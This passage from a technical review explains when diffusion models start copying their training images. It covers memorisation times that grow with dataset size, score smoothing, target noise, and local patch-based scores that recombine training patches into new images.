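Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every step, so that after τ steps the network had seen every image exactly τ times. If memorisation depended only on the number of views, τ_mem would be the same for every n, but it still grew in proportion to n. On faces, this control covered only 128 to 512 images. They extended it to 4,096 training points with a simpler problem, a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions and a network of about 100,000 weights, and τ_mem again grew in proportion to n. In another small network, Favero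 and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to the full set of 128 points, and τ_mem hardly changed.

The weight of each image in the loss explains these results. The loss is an average over n images, so each image contributes 1/n of the gradient when a step uses the whole set. With small batches, an image is missing from most steps but counts for more when it appears, so its average contribution per step is still 1/n. A larger set therefore delays copying even when every step uses every image. Copying starts when the accumulated contribution τ/n reaches a certain value, about 300 for the U-Net on faces.

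### Half-billion-weight networks and text

Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger networks. They used the Adam optimiser to train U-Nets with about 500 million weights for 262,144 steps on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the copy rate ranged from 100% for small sets to 1% for the largest.

τ_mem was the point in training when the gap between the validation and training losses first exceeded a fixed threshold. It grew as a power of the training-set size n, with an exponent close to one. A fit to sets of at most 2,048 images predicted τ_mem for 16,384 images with an error of 12%. A developer could therefore measure τ_mem on small subsets, where copying starts soon, and extrapolate to decide when to stop a long run on the full set.

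The network trained on 16,384 images reached its lowest FID around τ_mem. When training stopped there, its FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images was 5.4 and its copy rate was 0%. Unlike in the experiment on faces, FID did not stay flat for long before copying began, so the best time to stop was just as the network began to overfit.

Favero and colleagues also compared two networks that shared no training images, and did so throughout training, whereas Kadkhodaie and colleagues had compared such networks only at the end. Each network trained on 2,048 CelebA faces, and both generated images from the same starting noise, with the same noise added during sampling. Until τ_mem, the two networks produced nearly identical images. After that, their images grew steadily less alike, and each network's output moved towards its own training set. Two networks can therefore learn nearly the same function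 before they start copying, even when their separate training sets are small enough to be copied.

The law also holds for text. Favero and colleagues trained MD4, a diffusion model that hides random characters and learns to fill them in, on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters from Wikipedia, using a transformer with 165 million weights. Its validation loss fell, then rose sharply at a time proportional to n. The model then began to generate training passages with only a few wrong letters. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned images, the time at which the training and validation losses separated was also proportional to n.

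### What a network knows when training stops

At τ_mem, a network may have learned only part of the distribution. The two CelebA networks agreed on faces that had coherent details but were not consistent as a whole. Favero and colleagues studied this kind of partial learning with an artificial grammar, where a program can check whether each generated sentence is valid.

The grammar has 16 symbols and three levels. At each level, every symbol expands into a pair of symbols by one of four equally likely rules, so a sentence has eight symbols and there are 262,144 valid sentences. In earlier work, Favero and coauthors had found that learning all the rules takes about

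v m^(L+1)

training sentences, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules per symbol and L the number of levels. That is 4,096 sentences here, and the number of training steps required is proportional to the same quantity.

With 256 training sentences, the network produced valid sentences only by copying. With 16,384, more than 85% of its sentences were valid before copying started. As with images, τ_mem was proportional to n.

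In a second grammar, with five levels and three rules per symbol, learning every rule takes about 12,000 sentences. A network trained on only 1,024 sentences learned the lower levels, which govern neighbouring symbols. Its errors at the top two levels fell only when it began to copy its training sentences. Until then, two networks trained on separate sets of sentences agreed with each other even though both made these errors, so comparing them would not have revealed the errors they shared.

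These results qualify the claim that τ_gen doesn't depend on n. The time needed to learn a rule depends on the grammar, but a network can learn the rule before it starts copying only if the training set is large enough to reveal it. Early stopping prevents copying whether or not the training set is large enough, but if it is too small, the model gets local details right and the overall structure wrong.

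### Training times as inverse eigenvalues

Bonnaire and colleagues derive the two training times in the random-features model that George and colleagues had solved for unlimited training time. At a fixed noise level, the learned score is

Aφ(x)/√p, with φ(x) = tanh(Wx/√d).

Here W holds the fixed random weights that produce the p features φ(x), and A holds the trained weights. The loss is quadratic in A, which makes gradient descent exactly solvable. Let U be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the noisy training points. With a small learning rate and a start at A = 0,

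A(τ) = A_∞ (I − exp(−cUτ)),

where A_∞ is the final solution and c depends on the learning rate, the noise level, d and p, but not on n. Along an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue λ, the remaining error shrinks as exp(−cλτ). The network therefore needs about 1/(cλ) steps to learn that direction, and the eigenvalues of U determine all the training times.

In high dimensions, the features of a noisy copy of the training point yᵢ behave like the sum of three parts: a linear function of the input, a random vector ωᵢ that belongs to yᵢ, and a random part that changes with each draw of the noise. Leaving out cross terms that matter little when n is much larger than d, this gives

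U ≈ a WWᵀ/d + (v²/n) Σᵢ ωᵢωᵢᵀ + s² I.

The constants a, v² and s² depend on the noise level and the function tanh. Suppose p is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d. The entries of W have variance 1, so the first term has d eigenvalues of about ap/d. Each ωᵢ has squared length of about p, and the n vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the second term contributes n eigenvalues of about v²p/n.

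| Directions in feature space | How many | Approximate eigenvalue | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of the input | d | ap/d | d/(cap) |
| One for each training point | n | v²p/n | n/(cv²p) |
| All others | p − n − d | s² | no effect on either loss |

Every training point contributes to the same d linear directions, so more data doesn't reduce their eigenvalues. The direction of a single training point, by contrast, receives only that point's share of the average, which is 1/n. Dividing the two times gives

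τ_mem/τ_gen ≈ (a/v²)(n/d).

The data in this model follow an isotropic Gaussian, whose true score is linear, so the fast directions contain everything the network needs to generalise. The training and test losses fall together on the fast timescale, but on the slow one the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises. In simulations with d = 100, p = 6,400 and n between 400 and 3,200, the losses separated at the predicted times.

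The eigenvalues in the second group range from s² + v²(1 − √(p/n))² to s² + v²(1 + √(p/n))², and the smallest one sets τ_mem. τ_mem is proportional to n only when the network has many more features than training points.

For photographs, the true score is not linear and no comparable calculation exists. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that neural networks' known tendency to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones plays the same role. At low noise, the true score is smoother than the empirical score, which changes abruptly between training points.

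### The time needed to fit one training point

Favero and colleagues reach the same law for a broader class of models, using the scorelets that describe the pull around a training point. They treat training as regression with a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. This describes very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little during training that the kernel stays fixed. For inputs a small distance r apart, they assume

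K ≈ K₀ − C r^ν,

where ν is 1 for a standard network with ReLU units and 2 for random features.

As before, the network learns a pattern in a time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. A scorelet is generally a mixture of eigenvectors, but the average eigenvalue in the mixture is easy to estimate, by dividing the kernel's response to the scorelet by the scorelet's mean square:

1. The Gaussian bell around one training point holds 1/n of the noisy training data. The scorelet has values of about σ there and is zero elsewhere, so its mean square is proportional to σ²/n.
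2. The kernel's response is an average over pairs of inputs. Both inputs must come from the same bell, which gives a factor of 1/n², and the two scorelet values give a factor of σ².
3. The constant K₀ cancels, because the scorelet has opposite signs on opposite sides of the training point. The inputs are about σ apart, so the next term, C r^ν, adds a factor of σ^ν.
4. Dividing σ^(2+ν)/n² by σ²/n gives an average eigenvalue proportional to σ^ν/n.

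At least one component of the scorelet therefore takes a time of at least the order of

n/σ^ν.

The true score excites eigenvectors whose eigenvalues don't depend on n, so the time needed to learn it to a given accuracy doesn't either.

Because of the new factor σ^ν, halving the noise doubles the fitting time for ν = 1 and quadruples it for ν = 2. This may help explain why trained networks fit the exact score so poorly at the lowest noise levels. By the same reasoning, if an image appears k times in the training set, its bell holds k/n of the data, so the time falls to n/(kσ^ν) and the network should fit that image sooner.

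The result is a lower bound on the time needed to fit the slowest component, so the network might fit enough of the scorelet to copy before then. Favero and colleagues therefore tested it by training a network with one hidden layer on 64-dimensional Gaussian data. The training and test losses separated at a time proportional to n and to 1/σ, as the formula predicts for ν = 1. The result was similar when they initialised the network outside the lazy regime, so that its weights moved substantially.

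### Fitting the training data without copying it

Both derivations predict when a network starts to overfit, but neither describes the samples the network generates. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, from August 2026, gives an exact theory of both for the lazy regime and finds that a network can overfit without copying its training data.

The theory uses kernels of the form h(x·x′/d), trains a separate model at each noise level, and lets n and d grow in proportion. In high dimensions, two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, so x·x′/d is close to zero and h is nearly a straight line. Two noisy copies of the same training point have much more in common, so for them the curvature of h matters. For data with mean zero, the learned denoiser therefore behaves like

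D(x) ≈ Mx + bᵢ near training point yᵢ,

D(x) ≈ Mx everywhere else,

with a matrix M that is the same for all inputs and a separate offset bᵢ for each training point. Training passes through three stages.

| Training time | Output on a noisy training image | Output on a noisy new image | Squared error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to d | mostly a linear function of the input | the same linear function | lowest in this stage |
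| A higher power of d | the training image | the mean of the data | total variance of the data |
| Longer than any power of d | the training image | a training image | twice the total variance |

In the first stage, M becomes a linear denoiser based on the sample covariance. The model learns the directions with the most variance first at low noise, but learns all directions at about the same rate at high noise. The offsets begin to grow on a timescale proportional to n, matching the slow timescale of the random-features model. A kernel with more curvature overfits sooner, and an exactly linear kernel never reaches zero training loss.

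A nonzero M passes some of the input noise through to the output, so the model can reach zero training loss only with M = 0 and bᵢ = yᵢ. In the second stage, the offsets therefore grow while M shrinks, and the model loses what it had learned about the covariance. A new image has no offset, so once M reaches zero, the model returns the mean of the data, which is zero here.

The model approaches the empirical denoiser only in the third stage. Given a new image, it then returns a training image that is nearly uncorrelated with the correct answer. The squared error combines the variance of both images, which is why it doubles.

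During sampling, a trajectory is nearly orthogonal to every training point, so it never comes close enough to one for an offset to matter. The samples therefore follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance depends on the sample covariance and the training time. The paper proves this for training times up to d^(1+c) with c below 1/6, which include the start of the second stage, and conjectures it for the rest of that stage. A model that returned the mean at every noise level would produce neither good samples nor copies, because the sampling ODE would shrink all the starting noise to the mean.

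This refines the two-time picture by separating the start of overfitting from the start of copying. Favero and colleagues measured τ_mem from the gap between the losses, and in their image experiments copies appeared at about that time. Bonnaire and colleagues saw a delay between overfitting and copying, which the new theory also predicts.

The length of the delay does not carry over to real networks. In Bonnaire and colleagues' run with 1,024 images, n and d were equal, as the theory roughly requires, yet nearly half of the generated images were copies after 1.62 million steps. Unlike a U-Net, a lazy model of this kind can't learn new features or use the arrangement of the pixels, and at these training set sizes it can generate only Gaussian samples. The theory also excludes data close to a low-dimensional surface. The paper names all of these as reasons its conclusions might not apply to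 a model.

The lowest test loss may not mark the best time to stop training. In the paper's simulation with 720 dimensions and 800 training points, one choice of training times had a higher score error than the optimal choice but gave samples slightly closer to the true distribution when sampling stopped early.

### From fixed noise levels to real training

All three derivations treat one noise level at a time. A real network uses the same weights at every level, so what it learns at one level affects the others, and none of the derivations accounts for this. They also give each noise level its own training time, whereas the experiments measure a single τ_mem for the whole sampler.

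The scorelet calculation assumes that σ is much smaller than the distances between training points, but the exchange experiment by Dodson and colleagues showed that intermediate noise levels determine whether a network copies. At those levels, the factor of 1/n should still apply as long as one training point has nearly all the posterior weight. The factor of σ^ν may not apply, because it relies on inputs being close together.

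The number of steps also depends on the optimiser. The theories describe gradient descent with very small steps, while developers usually train diffusion models with Adam. On the mixture of two Gaussians, Bonnaire and colleagues found that Adam reached both τ_gen and τ_mem in far fewer steps than SGD, and that τ_mem was still proportional to n. Favero and colleagues compared the two optimisers, each at its largest stable learning rate. In the network with one hidden layer, the times differed by a constant factor, and on a grammar they were nearly the same. The figure of 300 steps per image therefore applies only to one network, dataset and optimiser. A developer who wanted to stop early would have to measure it again for each new combination.

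## Smoothing the score, and the role of noisy training targets

Neural networks tend to learn gradual changes before abrupt ones, so a network that has not finished fitting the empirical score has usually learned a smoother version of it. Smoothing the score's abrupt changes between training points weakens the pull towards each point. In simple cases, we can calculate what the smoothed score generates.

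### Two training points with a softer switch

For the training points −1 and +1, the exact denoiser at low noise returns −1 for every negative input and +1 for every positive one. Suppose that we replace its output at x with the average over a window from x − w to x + w. Between −w and w, the window contains inputs of both signs and the average is x/w. Outside this range, the output is still −1 or +1. With the clock s = −ln σ, a trajectory between −w and w follows

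dx/ds = x/w − x.

If w is less than 1, x/w is farther from zero than x, so trajectories still move outwards, but more slowly, and end on a training point unless they start at exactly zero. If w is greater than 1, all trajectories drift to the midpoint. Every point between −1 and +1 stays where it is only when w = 1. A fixed amount of smoothing can therefore still lead to copying, and too much gives a single average sample.

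*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) solves a case in which the window widens as the noise falls, with w = 1 − κσ for a constant κ. The position x of a trajectory inside the range then stays proportional to 1 − κσ as σ falls, so the trajectory ends at x/(1 − κσ). With κ = 1, a trajectory at x = 0.3 when σ = 0.3 ends at 0.43, whereas the exact score takes it to +1.

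Small networks learn almost exactly this function. Chen trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units at a fixed noise level, using weight decay. In one dimension, weight decay penalises the total bending of the learned function f, ∫|f″(x)| dx. Chen proves that at low noise the smoothed score has nearly the least total bending possible for its accuracy. Its bending is at most 1 + 8√ε times the minimum among functions whose squared error, multiplied by σ², is below ε.

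Most trajectories still end at the training points under the smoothed score. Suppose the sampler follows the exact score down to σ and the smoothed one from there. The noisy points are then normally distributed around −1 and +1, and only those more than κσ from their training point, in the direction of the other one, end between the two. For κ = 1, about 16% of the points do. The proof requires ε below 0.015, and therefore κ above about 1.9, which reduces the share to less than 3%. The share could be larger if a network also smooths the score at higher noise.

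### Spreading samples along a surface

If the two training points lie on a line in d dimensions, each perpendicular component of the score is −x/σ², where x is the coordinate in that direction. These components are linear, so averaging them over a symmetric window doesn't change them. Smoothing therefore weakens the pull along the line but still pulls samples towards the line at full strength. Stopping early with the exact score would leave noise in all d directions.

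*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for any number of training points on a flat surface. The squared distance from x to a training point is the squared distance to the surface plus a squared distance along it. The first part is the same for every training point, so it cancels from the posterior weights. Averaging the score over a window of the same shape everywhere is equivalent to smoothing log p̂. Kernel density estimation instead smooths the density itself, which spreads samples off the surface as well as along it.

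The smoothing must be wide enough to bridge the gaps between training points. Take a long row of points a distance L apart, and smooth the low-noise denoiser with a Gaussian of standard deviation h. The largest distance between x and the denoiser's output along the row falls from L/2 to about

(L/π) exp(−2π²h²/L²).

This is 19% of the original distance at h = L/4 and 0.5% at h = L/2. At h = L/2, trajectories hardly move along the row before sampling stops, so the samples fill the gaps.

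Curvature limits how wide the smoothing can be. When Chen trained networks on evenly spaced points on a circle, this time without weight decay, the samples fell on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points and formed a polygon. If the circle has radius R and neighbouring points are a distance L apart, the middle of each line lies about L²/(8R) inside the circle. This gap is about 8% of the radius with eight training points and about 2% with 16. Farghly and colleagues smoothed the exact score for points on a wavy circle. Light smoothing preserved the waves, stronger smoothing gave a plain circle, and still stronger smoothing moved all samples to the centre.

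The theorem for curved surfaces compares ordinary smoothing with smoothing that acts only along the surface. The two distributions differ little if the smoothing perpendicular to the surface is small compared with the surface's reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the surface has a unique nearest point on it. For a sphere, it equals the radius. Gaussian smoothing has a perpendicular size of about h√(d − k) for a k-dimensional surface, and the theorem requires this to be less than 1/96 of the reach. With d = 3,072 and small k, h must then be below about 1/5,300 of the reach. Filling the gaps between training images with so little smoothing would take far more images than any collection has. A larger h might also work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem gives little support for ordinary smoothing of pixel images.

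### Closed-form models without training

In *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023) use smoothing to build a generator that needs no neural network. At each sampling step, it shifts the current point by M small random vectors, evaluates the empirical denoiser at each shifted point, and averages the outputs. At low noise, each output is a training point, so the average is a barycentre, the mean of M training points with repeats allowed. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that every sample converges to such a barycentre as the step size approaches zero. For the training points −1 and +1, the only possible endpoints are M + 1 evenly spaced values from −1 to +1. The method gives more weight to groups of training points that are close together, so samples tend to blend similar examples.

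On butterfly photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, the method had a Kernel Inception Distance (KID) of 0.011, compared with 0.022 for a DDPM trained for over five hours on a GPU. KID is similar to FID, and lower is better. The method took 0.4 seconds per image on a laptop, partly because it looked up only the nearest training images and a few random ones. In the image experiments, it could start from training images with very light noise, at σ ≈ 0.02. At that noise level, it mostly averages a training image with its neighbours.

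Averages of butterfly photographs look plausible, although the details are soft, because the butterflies are in similar positions. An average of two unrelated photographs looks like a double exposure. For faces, Scarvelis and colleagues therefore applied the method to the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The resulting faces were varied and had a better KID than those of a variational autoencoder (0.092 against 0.108), but were not as good as those of leading diffusion models. The researchers also had to discard samples whose codes were identical to training codes.

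Farghly and colleagues found the same difference between codes and pixels. When they compressed each of 100 handwritten fours to 32 numbers, smoothing the score produced new, readable fours, while kernel density estimation soon produced unreadable shapes. With pixel images, ordinary smoothing stayed only slightly closer to the true surface than kernel density estimation did, and strong smoothing blurred the images. Smoothing along the known surface worked much better, but nobody knows that surface for real photographs. Farghly and colleagues suggest that network architecture must supply some of the missing guidance.

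### Penalties and large learning rates

Weight decay is one possible cause of smoothing, and Gu and colleagues found that strong weight decay can greatly reduce copying. Tikhonov regularisation, which Baptista and colleagues studied, has a different effect. It penalises the average squared size of the score. If the penalty is c times that average, with the same weighting as the loss, the best score is the empirical score divided by 1 + c. Near a training point, a sample's distance to it then shrinks as σ^(1/(1+c)) instead of σ, so for a fixed c, sampling to σ = 0 still ends on the training point. Chen points out that such penalties weaken the pull towards the data surface, so samples approach it more slowly.

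*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large learning rate can make training favour smooth functions without any penalty term. On a parabola with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges if λ is greater than 2/η. A large learning rate therefore allows training to settle only where the loss is fairly flat. In the paper's network, a minimum that is both flat and low requires a learned score whose slope varies little. But at low noise, any close fit to the empirical score needs a slope that varies by at least order 1/σ².

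Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for one-dimensional data, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed input weights, and a single, sufficiently small noise level. If η exceeds a constant times σ², training can't settle stably at a minimum whose loss is arbitrarily close to that of the empirical score. The result also holds for gradient descent on the exact loss, so it doesn't depend on randomness in the gradients. However, with the limit on the output weights that they suggest, the gap in loss that the theorem guarantees shrinks as σ²⁰, which is too small to guarantee new samples.

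In their experiment with ten training points in the plane, a learning rate of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a rate of 2 gave samples close to a Gaussian fitted to them. At a fixed learning rate, raising the dimension to 400 also reduced copying and gave nearly Gaussian samples. Large learning rates can therefore prevent copying while the network learns only the mean and covariance. Bonnaire and colleagues showed with U-Nets that ordinary learning rates don't prevent copying in image models trained for long enough on small sets.

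### Temperature and networks that do not receive the noise level

*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* proposes two changes to training. One, temperature smoothing, divides the exponents in the posterior weights by a number T greater than 1. At noise level σ, this gives the weights that would normally apply at the higher level σ√T. At low noise, the network then learns an average over several nearby training images instead of a single image.

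Noise unconditioning removes σ from the network's inputs, so the network must infer the noise level from the image. If training spreads the noise levels evenly on a logarithmic scale, the exact solution weights each training point by roughly ‖x − yᵢ‖^(−(d−2)). With d = 3,072, a training image that is 1% closer than another gets about 10¹³ times the other's weight. The exact solution is therefore hardly smoother than it is when the network is given σ, and any large benefit must come from how the network learns it.

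Standard training on 1,000 pictures of cats and 200 of caracals, a wild cat with long ears, led to copying. Both changes gave new images, and temperature smoothing produced, for example, a grey animal with a caracal's face and short ears. The paper also measured how far one denoising step separates two nearby points on the border between training images. At low noise, trained networks separated the points much less than the exact score did and behaved more like the exact score at a high temperature, which is direct evidence that networks smooth the switch between training images.

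The table shows FID against training images. The last two rows use the strongest smoothing tested, which averages over 100 neighbours.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.49 | 7.25 |
| Without the noise level as input | 7.33 | 7.07 |
| High temperature, neighbours chosen by pixels | 50.81 | 61.97 |
| High temperature, neighbours chosen by features | 7.96 | 8.40 |

Choosing neighbours by the features of an image classifier avoids most of the damage because, as with the butterflies, the images being averaged have similar content.

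### Does noise in the training target matter?

For a noisy input x made from a clean image y, the network's training target is (y − x)/σ², which equals the empirical score only on average. In *Generalization through variance*, Vastola (2025) argues that the variance of this target is a main reason diffusion models generate new data.

In the two-point example at σ = 0.3, the target at x = 0 is +11.1 or −11.1 with equal probability, while the empirical score is zero. At x = 0.3, the target almost always points to +1. The target's variance is therefore largest in the gap between training points, which errors in the score could help fill. However, only about 0.1% of the noisy training inputs at this noise level fall within 0.1 of the midpoint.

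Vastola treats the learned score as the empirical score plus a random error that depends on which noisy inputs occurred in training. Averaged over many possible training runs, the ODE sampler behaves as if it had extra noise. For a model that is linear in F fixed features and trains on P noisy inputs, the variance of this extra noise is proportional to F/P and to an average of the target variance. As F/P goes to zero, the extra noise disappears and the model copies its training data. In a one-dimensional example with training points at −1, 0 and 1, larger F/P and earlier stopping changed the average distribution more, both at the training points and in the gaps between them. Bigger changes were not always better, and in the simplest version of the theory the extra noise can push trajectories out of the gaps.

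The theory fits the observation that models tend to copy isolated training images, since such an image has no close competitors and its target therefore has little variance. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that independently trained networks often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same new image. Random errors large enough to carry trajectories away from the training images should differ between training runs. Vastola suggests that the sampler averages out the errors, but then they can't easily explain why the image is new.

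Bertrand and colleagues tested the claim by making the targets less noisy. Computing the exact target requires comparing every input with all n training images, which is too slow. Their estimator takes the image y that produced x, adds M − 1 randomly drawn training images, calculates the posterior weights among these M images alone, and uses the weighted average as the target.

Including the source image keeps the estimate unbiased. If the M images are shuffled, each is equally likely to be the source before x is observed, so the weights are exactly the probabilities that each image produced x. The weighted average is then the expected source given x and the set of M images. Averaging it over all possible sets gives the expected source given x alone, which is the empirical denoiser's output. The target's variance can only fall, because the weighted average removes the uncertainty about which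 image in the set was the source.

They trained flow matching models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with M = 128, 256 and 1,000. FID was the same as with ordinary targets or slightly better, on both training and test images and with two different feature networks. The improvement grew steadily with M. If target noise were the main cause of generalisation, reducing it should have made the test results worse.

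The estimator doesn't remove all the noise, though. Suppose that two of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images share the posterior weight equally. With M = 1,000, the random draw includes the other image only about 2% of the time. Otherwise, the target is the source image, as in ordinary training. The estimator averages effectively only when more than about 50 images share the weight. It therefore leaves most of the variance in place where a few similar images share the weight, and Vastola's theory depends on the variance there.

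This gap probably matters little for photographs. For CIFAR-10, little target noise remains below σ = 4, yet a network that takes over from the exact field at that level still generates new images. Theory also shows that generalisation doesn't require target noise. The random-features model of Bonnaire and colleagues is trained on the exact average over the noise and still generalises before it starts to overfit. Together with the FID results, this is strong evidence that target noise isn't the main cause of generalisation in high-dimensional image models.

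Target noise could still help fill gaps between training points in low dimensions, particularly in a model with many features and few noisy training inputs. On the two-moons dataset, many training points share the weight until late in sampling, so the targets stay noisy for much of the process. Vastola's worked examples have one or two dimensions, but Bertrand and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of target on such data, so the question remains open.

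## Local scores that recombine patches

A closed-form score can generate new images without any smoothing if each output pixel depends on only part of the noisy input. Different parts of the picture can then follow different training images.

### The local score formula

Write x_p for the value of pixel p in the noisy image and Ω for a patch of pixels around it. The squared error of a denoiser is a sum over pixels, so we can optimise the estimate for each pixel separately. If that estimate may use only the noisy values in the patch, the best choice is the expected clean value of p given those values. For a finite training set, Bayes' rule gives it in the same way as for whole images:

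wᵢ(x; σ, p) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²_Ω/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²_Ω/2σ²),

D̂_p(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ, p) yᵢ,p.

The subscript Ω means the distance counts only pixels in the patch around p, and yᵢ,p is the value of pixel p in training image i. The local score at p is (D̂_p − x_p)/σ². If the patch covers the whole image, this is the empirical score. With a smaller patch, each pixel has its own posterior weights. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived this formula in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* and used it as a generator that needs no training.

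The proof that the empirical score leads back to training images assumes that the empirical score is the exact score of the noised training set. The proof does not apply to the local version, which is generally not the score of any distribution over whole images. A score's Jacobian must be symmetric, but in the local version two neighbouring pixels with different posterior weights can affect each other with different strengths.

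### Two training images, many mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Let black be −1 and white +1, and let S_p be the sum of the noisy values in the patch around p. Expanding the squares, as in the earlier example with two training points, gives

D̂_p(x; σ) = tanh(S_p/σ²).

If the patch is the whole image, S_p is the same at every pixel, so all pixels move towards the same value and the image ends up entirely black or entirely white. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, S_p varies across the image. Suppose the nine noisy values around one pixel add up to 6 and those around a distant pixel add up to −6. At σ = 2, the first pixel moves towards 0.91 and the second towards −0.91. The pixels around each one tend to move the same way, which reinforces both movements as the noise falls.

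In the limit of zero noise, tanh returns only −1 or +1, so every pixel must have the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch have the colour of the central one. On a 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around, such stripes alone give about 4.9 million different images.

For general training sets, Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the generated patch around it. The proof assumes that the image and its rate of change both converge at the end of sampling. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. Neighbouring pixels are compatible because their patches overlap, but distant pixels can come from different training images.

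### Translation symmetry

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance. Without locality, it adds little variety to the samples, because the best equivariant denoiser is the empirical denoiser for a training set that includes every shifted copy of every image. Sampling with this denoiser returns shifted training images.

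A local score can compare the patch around each pixel with training patches from any position, so a texture from the corner of one photograph can appear in the middle of a new image. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images supply about 51 million training patches, one for each pixel of each image.

Real convolutional networks break the symmetry at the edges. They usually pad the image with zeros, and the zeros in a patch show how close its centre is to the border. Kamb and Ganguli's main model therefore compares a patch only with training patches that overlap the border in the same way.

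### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two types of convolutional network without attention layers, U-Nets and ResNets. They ran a deterministic sampler from the same starting noise, once with the network and once with the formula, and compared the two images. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the formula's prediction accounts for.

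The formula's only setting is the patch size at each stage of sampling, which was fitted to the trained networks. The patch shrinks as the noise falls, and is less than about five pixels across near the end of sampling.

| Images | Median r², ResNet | Median r², U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothes | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA faces, 32 × 32 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

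The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the best network on each dataset, including 0.95 for CIFAR-10. With either set of figures, the formula predicts which new image a given network will generate from a given noise input, which is much more specific than predicting the copy rate.

The U-Net trained on faces matched a version of the formula that compares patches only at the same position. Its output at any pixel can depend on the whole image, and therefore on where that pixel is. Each output pixel of the ResNet depends on at most 17 × 17 input pixels, so it can't depend on position when it is far from the border. Position is informative in CelebA because eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places.

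The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often gave the same faulty garment. When the patches are only a few pixels wide, one part of the image can start to form a leg without any information about how many legs are forming elsewhere.

Attention layers let distant parts of an image affect each other directly, which violates the locality assumption. For a public CIFAR-10 U-Net with attention, the local formula's predictions matched the network's images with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact empirical score. Kamb and Ganguli sorted the results into three rough groups. In the largest, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a less coherent mosaic with a similar layout. In another, both images were incoherent. In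 the remaining group, the network's image was coherent but looked quite different from the prediction.

### Local denoising in other architectures

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) studied two U-Nets and two transformers trained on CIFAR-10. On noisy training images, all four were close to the exact denoiser at low and high noise but differed from it substantially for σ between 0.3 and 10, where their outputs were similar to each other.

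For one of the U-Nets, Niedoba and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel responds to small changes in each input pixel. Half of the total response came from a 3 × 3 patch at σ = 0.03 and from a 13 × 13 patch at σ = 30. The other networks gave consistent results.

A network can denoise locally and still achieve a low training loss at many noise levels. At low noise, a small patch of a noisy training image is enough to identify the image it came from. At high noise, the estimates from the patch and from the whole image are both averages over much of the training set. In both cases the local estimate is close to the exact one. The two can differ on inputs from sampling trajectories, where the networks' outputs were closer to the local estimate below σ = 3. Local denoising may be the extrapolation mechanism that Song and colleagues left unexplained.

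Niedoba and colleagues also built a generator that denoises many patches and averages the results where they overlap. It compares patches only at the same position and takes their shapes from the measured responses of a trained network. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) derives the same patch estimates as a special case of a weighted average over training images.

The generated images had layouts and colours similar to the networks' images but contained obvious artefacts, because small errors from the middle of sampling built up. Their average similarity to the networks' images, measured with a copy-detection network, was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for both the exact denoiser and a Gaussian denoiser, and 0.23 for the smoothed closed-form model of Scarvelis and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had required a similarity above 0.6 to count two images as matching.

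### Locality from the data or from the architecture

Transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, so convolution can't be the only source of locality. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to correlations between pixels. The best linear denoiser is the Gaussian one given earlier, which multiplies the noisy image, minus the mean, by C(C + σ²I)⁻¹. Each row of this matrix contains the weights of all the input pixels in the estimate of one pixel. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the largest weights form a compact spot around the pixel being estimated. As σ falls, that pixel's own noisy value becomes more reliable and the spot shrinks. At σ = 0 the matrix is the identity, so each pixel's estimate depends only on its own value.

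On CIFAR-10, the measured responses of a U-Net and a diffusion transformer resembled these spots. On CelebA-HQ, where all the faces are centred and the same size, a U-Net's responses instead followed facial features, including correlations between the two eyes.

Lukoianov and colleagues then changed the correlations deliberately. They added a faint W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that each pixel of the W carried information about the colour of the others. They then trained a new U-Net on these images. At noise levels low enough for the W to stand out, the network's responses took the shape of the W. The architecture was still convolutional, so the non-local pattern came from the data.

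They also used the covariance to choose the patches in the local formula, keeping the pixels whose weight was more than 2% of the largest in the row. This removes the need to measure a trained network. The first version of the paper reports the average r² between each method's images and those of a U-Net without attention:

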